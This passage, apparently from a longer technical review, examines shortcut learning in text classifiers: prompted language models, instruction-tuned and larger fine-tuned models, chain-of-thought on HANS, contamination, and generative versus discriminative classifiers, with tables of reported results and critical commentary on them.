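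Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains one classifier to be as biased as possible and treats the examples that are hard for it as counterexamples. This assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption is reasonable in the most troublesome cases, because their models needed no counterexamples when the core feature was easier to extract. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) instead searches a trained model's internal representation for signs of a shortcut and retrains the model to ignore what it finds.

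Robustness methods commonly use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings, including some methods that don't need group labels for training. Izmailov and colleagues, for example, stopped training group DRO when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, and its performance on CivilComments depended heavily on this early stopping. A developer who has not identified the groups cannot measure worst-group accuracy.

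None of the five robustness methods consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, whose tests do not target a single known shortcut. Multi-task learning needs only additional datasets, but most of its benefit on PAWS came from counterexamples that one of those datasets happened to contain.

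## Prompted and generative language models as classifiers

A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts a dataset contains can avoid training on it. A large language model will classify a film review if the prompt includes the review and asks whether it is positive or negative. With in-context learning, the prompt also includes a few labelled examples. Since the developer doesn't fine-tune the model on thousands of labelled reviews, the model can't learn from them that Adams's films usually get good reviews. This might explain why in-context learning did better than fine-tuning on most of the unfamiliar data in Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, though worse on familiar data.

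The argument has two weak points. The first is that a few examples can contain a shortcut as easily as a large dataset can. Suppose a prompt has four positive and four negative reviews, and some irrelevant feature occurs in half of all reviews regardless of their label. The chance that it appears in all four reviews with one label and none with the other is 1 in 128. Among 1,000 independent features of this kind, about eight would do so.

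A prompted model may also have learned from labelled data already. After pretraining, developers usually train language models further on instructions and worked examples from many tasks, which may include sentiment or NLI datasets.

### Planting a shortcut in the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models pick up a shortcut from the prompt alone. They wrote prompts with four labelled examples and added a trigger to the end of every example with one of the two labels. The trigger was either the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label, so a model that followed the trigger would misclassify them. The table averages their results for four sizes of OPT, a family of language models from 2022, over three sentiment datasets and one dataset of offensive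 posts.

| Model | Accuracy without triggers | Fall with the trigger word | Fall with the trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT 2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| OPT 6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| OPT 13B | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The triggers did not simply make the text harder to understand. On the sentiment datasets, adding them only to the prompt's examples changed accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 6.4 points, and adding them only to the test texts changed it by less than 4.

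A single example containing the trigger was enough to create the shortcut. In prompts with eight examples, putting a trigger in one of them lowered accuracy more than putting it in four of them. Adding more examples to the prompt generally weakened the effect, but choosing the examples that worked best on ordinary texts did not. A writing style could also act as a trigger. When the examples with one label were in Biblical or Shakespearean English, the models associated that style with the label.

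Tang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The trigger word affected the largest OPT model most, but the effect of the trigger sentence hardly changed with model size. In a second task, finding a film's director or a departure date in a text, the largest OPT model lost less accuracy than the smallest in all four comparisons. The trigger word barely affected the smaller of two GPT-2 models, but that model had scored only 50% to 52% on the sentiment datasets without a trigger, so it was probably guessing.

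"Lazy" is also too strong a word for the OPT models. The largest one was still right on about 71% of texts when the trigger word pointed to the wrong label, and on about 57% when the trigger sentence did. Its answers therefore depended on the opinion expressed in the text as well as on the triggers.

### Examples that fit two tasks

In the prompts with triggers, the trigger and the opinion each explained every label. Si and colleagues created the same kind of ambiguity with naturally occurring features in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one test, the examples labelled "1" were positive film reviews and those labelled "0" were negative restaurant reviews. The model then had to label positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, and its answers showed whether it had followed the opinion or the topic.

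They ran these tests in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which had only been pretrained, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt had 16 examples. The table gives the share of conflicting test examples on which the model followed the dataset's usual label, averaged over several competing features.

| Task | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
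|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| NLI | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Toxicity | 45.8% | 45.9% |

When the opinion and the final punctuation mark conflicted, both models followed the opinion at least 98% of the time. The OPT models did much worse with a trigger in the same position. GPT-3 was more than ten times as large as the largest OPT model and was given four times as many examples, which also makes it doubtful that size alone increases reliance on shortcuts.

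On NLI, by contrast, when word overlap and entailment predicted different labels, davinci's answer matched word overlap in 69.5% of cases and text-davinci-002's did in 39.2%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training had exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, its reliance on entailment came partly from training on labelled examples, which prompting is meant to make unnecessary.

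The toxicity scores are hard to interpret. A score near 50% could mean that the model relied equally on toxicity and another feature, such as the religion a comment mentions. It could also mean that the model gave nearly every comment the same label, because half of the test comments belong to each class whether they are classified by toxicity or by the other feature.

A developer can tell a prompted model what the task is. For text-davinci-002, an instruction to judge entailment raised the NLI figure from 66.1% to 81.0%. Replacing half of the examples with ones in which the two features disagreed raised it slightly less, to 77.5%. The instruction had little effect on davinci.

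Instructions were less effective for toxicity. Given an explicit instruction to identify toxic comments, text-davinci-002 labeled by toxicity in only 60.1% of cases where toxicity and religion implied different labels. It labeled by religion in 94.3% of such cases when the examples came with explanations that based the label on religion. The model could therefore identify which group a comment mentioned much more reliably than it could apply the dataset's definition of toxicity. Moderating comments with it would have required more than a clear instruction and 16 examples, though much stronger models have since replaced it.

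### Word overlap and step-by-step reasoning

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten language models on HANS, the challenge set for the word-overlap shortcuts. Each prompt contained eight examples from MultiNLI, and the test had 600 HANS pairs, half of them entailments. In a second, chain-of-thought version of the prompt, the examples included a written analysis before the answer, so that the model would reason in steps. The table shows seven of the models, all from 2023 or earlier.

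| Model | Entailments, answer only | Non-entailments, answer only | Entailments, with reasoning | Non-entailments, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 82% | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 81% | 97% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% | 97% | 58% |
| PaLM | 98% | 60% | 99% | 55% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 100% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | 94% | 68% | 98% | 51% |
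| CodeLlama 34B | 89% | 69% | 68% | 79% |

Most models did much worse on non-entailments than on entailments, as expected if they used the overlap shortcut, but they still did far better on non-entailments than BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI. With only eight labelled examples, GPT-4 averaged 80.5% across entailments and non-entailments, slightly above the 77.1% that Tu and colleagues reported for RoBERTa Large fine-tuned on 392,702 examples.

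Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with additional instruction training, did 21 points worse than PaLM on non-entailments when it answered directly, possibly because the additional training included NLI datasets with the same artifacts. In contrast, instruction training appears to have reduced GPT-3's preference for overlap in the ambiguous prompts, so its effect probably depends on the training examples.

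Most models made more errors on non-entailments with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-3's accuracy on them fell from 82% to 2%, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting can increase reliance on the overlap shortcuts. They also advise reporting accuracy for each label, because an average can hide these errors. For example, Flan-PaLM's average accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73% with chain-of-thought prompting, but it still labelled most non-entailments as entailments.

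The researchers found a similar problem outside classification when they asked models to turn statements into questions. They gave the models eight examples in which moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always worked. That rule fails on "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the verb to move is the second auxiliary, "haven't". Most models did well on new sentences that resembled the examples, but their accuracy varied greatly on sentences like this one. Reasoning tended to improve accuracy only on sentences that resembled the examples. Models with more computer code in their pretraining did better on the other sentences, but code gave no clear advantage on HANS.

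### Prompted models from 2024 and 2025

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested newer models and a different use of reasoning. Their prompts had eight examples, each with an argument for every label. The model then had to write an argument for each of "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" before choosing the label with the most valid argument. GPT-4o wrote the arguments for the examples, so people had to write only one sample explanation per label.

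Each cell in the table shows the result for an ordinary prompt first, then the result for a prompt with arguments for all labels. For HANS, the examples came from SNLI, and for PAWS, they came from QQP, so the SNLI and QQP columns measure accuracy on data from the same source as the examples.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0%, 90.3% | 88.1%, 88.9% | 83.7%, 78.9% | 65.2%, 70.9% |
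| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8%, 82.7% | 86.9%, 88.4% | 83.0%, 80.7% | 65.2%, 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2%, 84.0% | 73.1%, 85.4% | 81.1%, 81.6% | 58.1%, 66.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.5%, 80.5% | 81.0%, 84.5% | 81.1%, 70.8% | 69.5%, 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59.6%, 66.1% | 74.7%, 81.7% | 74.3%, 74.2% | 48.6%, 42.0% |

GPT-4o scored 88.1% on HANS with an ordinary prompt in Honda and Oka's test, while GPT-4 scored 80.5% in Mueller and colleagues' test, which used different examples and test pairs. Honda and Oka don't report entailments and non-entailments separately, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors follow the shortcut. The PAWS scores are less impressive, because a program that never answered "paraphrase" would score about 69% on the Quora version.

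Arguing for every label improved accuracy on most of the unfamiliar datasets but often lowered it on familiar ones. Phi-4 gained 6.4 points on PAWS and lost 10.3 on QQP. If a shortcut helps on QQP, a method that weakens it should have roughly this effect. But the method could also produce these numbers by making Phi-4 answer "paraphrase" less often. Telling these explanations apart would require accuracy by label.

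The benefit seems to come from considering each label in turn. On the three parts of the test set for ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a model, GPT-4o's accuracy was 71%, 61% and 62% with an ordinary prompt, 75%, 66% and 66% with step-by-step reasoning, and 77%, 68% and 68% with arguments for every label. When Honda and Oka requested these arguments without showing any in the examples, GPT-4o often wrote a general explanation instead, and accuracy was no better than with step-by-step reasoning.

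Reasoning helped GPT-4o on ANLI, although it had harmed most of the older models on HANS. The two studies don't establish that newer models have overcome the problem, because they used different models, datasets and styles of reasoning. The models of 2026 are also much more capable than any tested in these studies.

### Whether size gives protection

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, compared BERT with three much larger models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned all four, so their study tests the effect of using a larger model, not prompting.

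Their shortcuts were more varied than a single planted word. In Yelp reviews, for example, they inserted "honestly" into none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews and so on, up to all of the five-star reviews. Other versions used synonyms such as "frankly speaking", or began the review with the name of a country or a city. They also had a language model rewrite texts in a formal or casual register, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. In beer reviews, the task was to predict how the reviewer rated the beer's feel in the mouth, and the shortcut was the reviewer's opinion of its smell.

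Each shortcut has two test sets, one with the same link between shortcut and label as the training data and one with that link reversed or otherwise changed. The table gives the fall in macro F1, a score that counts every label equally, from the first set to the second.

| Shortcut and dataset | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", Yelp | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
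| Country or city, Yelp | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual, Yelp | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| "Honestly", emotions in online comments | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway, emotions | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Opinion of the smell, beer | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

Over all twelve tests, BERT's score fell by an average of 33 points, while the Llama models' scores fell by 11 to 16. This large improvement is expected from the earlier log-odds argument, because a classifier that identifies opinions more accurately gains less from a shortcut. But Llama 2 13B did worse on average than Llama 2 7B. Its fall of 56.2 points on one test was the largest in the study, although it was not statistically significant, so that result may not be stable.

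Style remained a problem for all the models, especially on the emotion dataset. Feature strength may be part of the reason, since features that change a whole passage were among the strongest in the August 2026 experiment. The rewriting may also have removed some of the emotion that the classifier was supposed to detect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting could have changed the correct label of some texts, particularly lukewarm reviews.

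They also tested three methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none worked against every type. One, A2R, selects the sentences that justify a label before making a prediction. It could leave out the sentence that named a country or city, and its score on Yelp fell by only 0.4 points when the link between that sentence and the label was reversed. The score fell by 36.2 points when the shortcut was the two authors' styles, which affect every sentence.

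### When nobody knows what the model has read

Researchers can inspect a fine-tuned classifier's labelled training data to check whether a test is out-of-distribution. A prompted model has only a few examples in its prompt, but it has also learned from a pretraining corpus that its developer may not have published. Honda and Oka use "out-of-distribution" for data that differ from the examples in the prompt. By this definition, HANS is out-of-distribution when the examples come from SNLI, even if the pretraining corpus included all of HANS.

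HANS has been public since 2019, so its examples could realistically have appeared in the models' training data, a problem called contamination. Mueller and colleagues could not rule out contamination in their tests. They asked the GPT models whether they had seen the data for the sentence-transformation tasks, and the replies did not indicate that they had. Bard, a Google chatbot outside the study, replied that it had seen datasets like HANS. Neither answer is good evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reply without any record of what was in its training data.

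These tests are still useful when contaminated. Memorising a test set should raise a model's score, so failures are usually easier to interpret than successes. GPT-4's 64% on HANS non-entailments indicates a weakness even if HANS was in its training data. GPT-4o's 88.1% overall may reflect an understanding of grammar, memory of HANS or both.

Researchers can also invent the link between a feature and a label. In Tang and colleagues' prompts for OPT, the sentence "This is a shortcut." stood for a particular label. OPT could not have learned this link in pretraining, so a change in its answers when they added the sentence shows what it learned from the prompt.

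A developer can also run an invariance test on newly written sentences, changing only an identity word or a director's name. This test doesn't require knowing whether the sentences resemble the pretraining data. Worst-group accuracy remains meaningful if the developer measures it on recent, privately labelled texts from the setting where the classifier will be used. None of these measurements shows how the model would perform on text unlike its pretraining data, and researchers cannot identify such text if the pretraining corpus is unpublished.

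### Scoring the text instead of the label

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they estimate P(label | text), the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier estimates P(text | label), which is how probable the text would be if the label were known. It then chooses

ŷ = arg max over y of [ log P(y) + Σⱼ log P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, y) ]

where xⱼ is the j-th word of the text. To build one from a language model, a developer puts the label in front of each training text and trains the model to predict the words that follow. To classify a new review, the developer runs the model once with "positive" in front and once with "negative", and compares the probabilities of the review's words.

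*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* claims that generative classifiers protect against shortcuts, with evidence mainly from images. Some protection is plausible because of how the two kinds of classifier are trained. Once a discriminative classifier can predict most labels from an easy cue, its loss is low and further training teaches it little else. A generative classifier still has to predict every word, so it must also learn how people express opinions.

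This can help only when the core feature is enough to determine the label. In the earlier log-odds example, where the director's name is stronger evidence than the opinion, an ideal generative classifier would also predict the label the name indicates, because Bayes' rule makes it equivalent to an ideal discriminative classifier.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on text in *Generative vs Discriminative?* and found that generative classifiers relied on shortcuts more than discriminative ones did. They had a language model rewrite the film reviews in SST-2 as either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the training data with the strongest correlation between style and sentiment, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones in Shakespearean English. They assigned styles to the test reviews at random and measured accuracy for each of the four combinations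 of style and sentiment.

The generative classifier, built from GPT-2, had a worst-group accuracy near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT. Kasa and colleagues argue that a failure in the groups where style and sentiment conflict indicates a shortcut. If GPT-2 had just been bad at processing Shakespearean English, it should have made errors on both positive and negative reviews in that style.

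They also report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both classifiers, which cannot come from a test with four equal groups. If one group had an accuracy of zero, the overall figure could be at most 75%. The figure may instead come from data with the original 90/10 link, where a rule that used only the style would score exactly 90%. BERT's 27% suggests that it also relied heavily on style.

Their explanation is that a generative classifier has to model everything that goes with a label, including the style, so it assigns a positive review in Shakespearean English a low probability under the positive label. A discriminative classifier can ignore the style. Another possible cause is that the generative classifier counts the same evidence repeatedly. If the style agrees with the label 90% of the time, it should contribute ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds, however many archaic words the review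 contains. A model that treats "doth" and "'tis" as separate clues would add 4.4 for the pair.

To separate the effect of the method from that of the model, Kasa and colleagues also trained small networks of nearly equal size on artificial numerical data. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the generative networks again did worse in the worst group. But this comparison has a flaw, because the spurious feature has two clusters of values within each label, one for the majority and one for the counterexamples, and the generative networks could model each feature, given the ones before it, only as a single bell-shaped curve. Their errors may come from this restriction, which doesn't apply to a language model that gives a separate probability to every possible next word.

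The researchers then compared the methods on CivilComments and added a hybrid. In its GPT-2 version, the label comes after the text, and the model learns to predict both but predicts only the label when classifying a comment. The masked version works similarly, except that the model fills in hidden words, as BERT does in pretraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy for models of three sizes without pretraining and for the standard pretrained models, which are about as large as the largest of the three.

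| Classifier | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, hybrid | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Masked model, hybrid | 0.0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

The two scores of zero probably arose because both models labelled every comment non-toxic, not because of identity words. Each model had an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.833, which is what this labelling would score if 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic. It would also get every toxic comment wrong, whichever group the comment mentioned.

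At the larger sizes, the generative classifier was consistently worse than BERT. The hybrids were better than BERT in five of the six comparisons, all except the one with the pretrained GPT-2 hybrid. This suggests that the harm comes from using the probability of the whole text to choose a label, not from learning to predict the text. Pretraining had no consistent effect. Compared with the 120-million-parameter models trained from scratch, the pretrained BERT did 2.6 points better and the pretrained masked hybrid 5.8 points better, but the pretrained GPT-2 hybrid did 13.4 points worse.

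These differences are uncertain, because Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed for all the text experiments, and McCoy, Min and Linzen showed how much results on rare examples can vary between seeds. Kasa and colleagues also acknowledge that BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture, size and pretraining, and caution that their conclusions may not apply to in-context learning. A prompted model usually predicts the label after reading the text, as the GPT-2 hybrid does, but it hasn't been trained on the dataset whose shortcuts the experiment measures.
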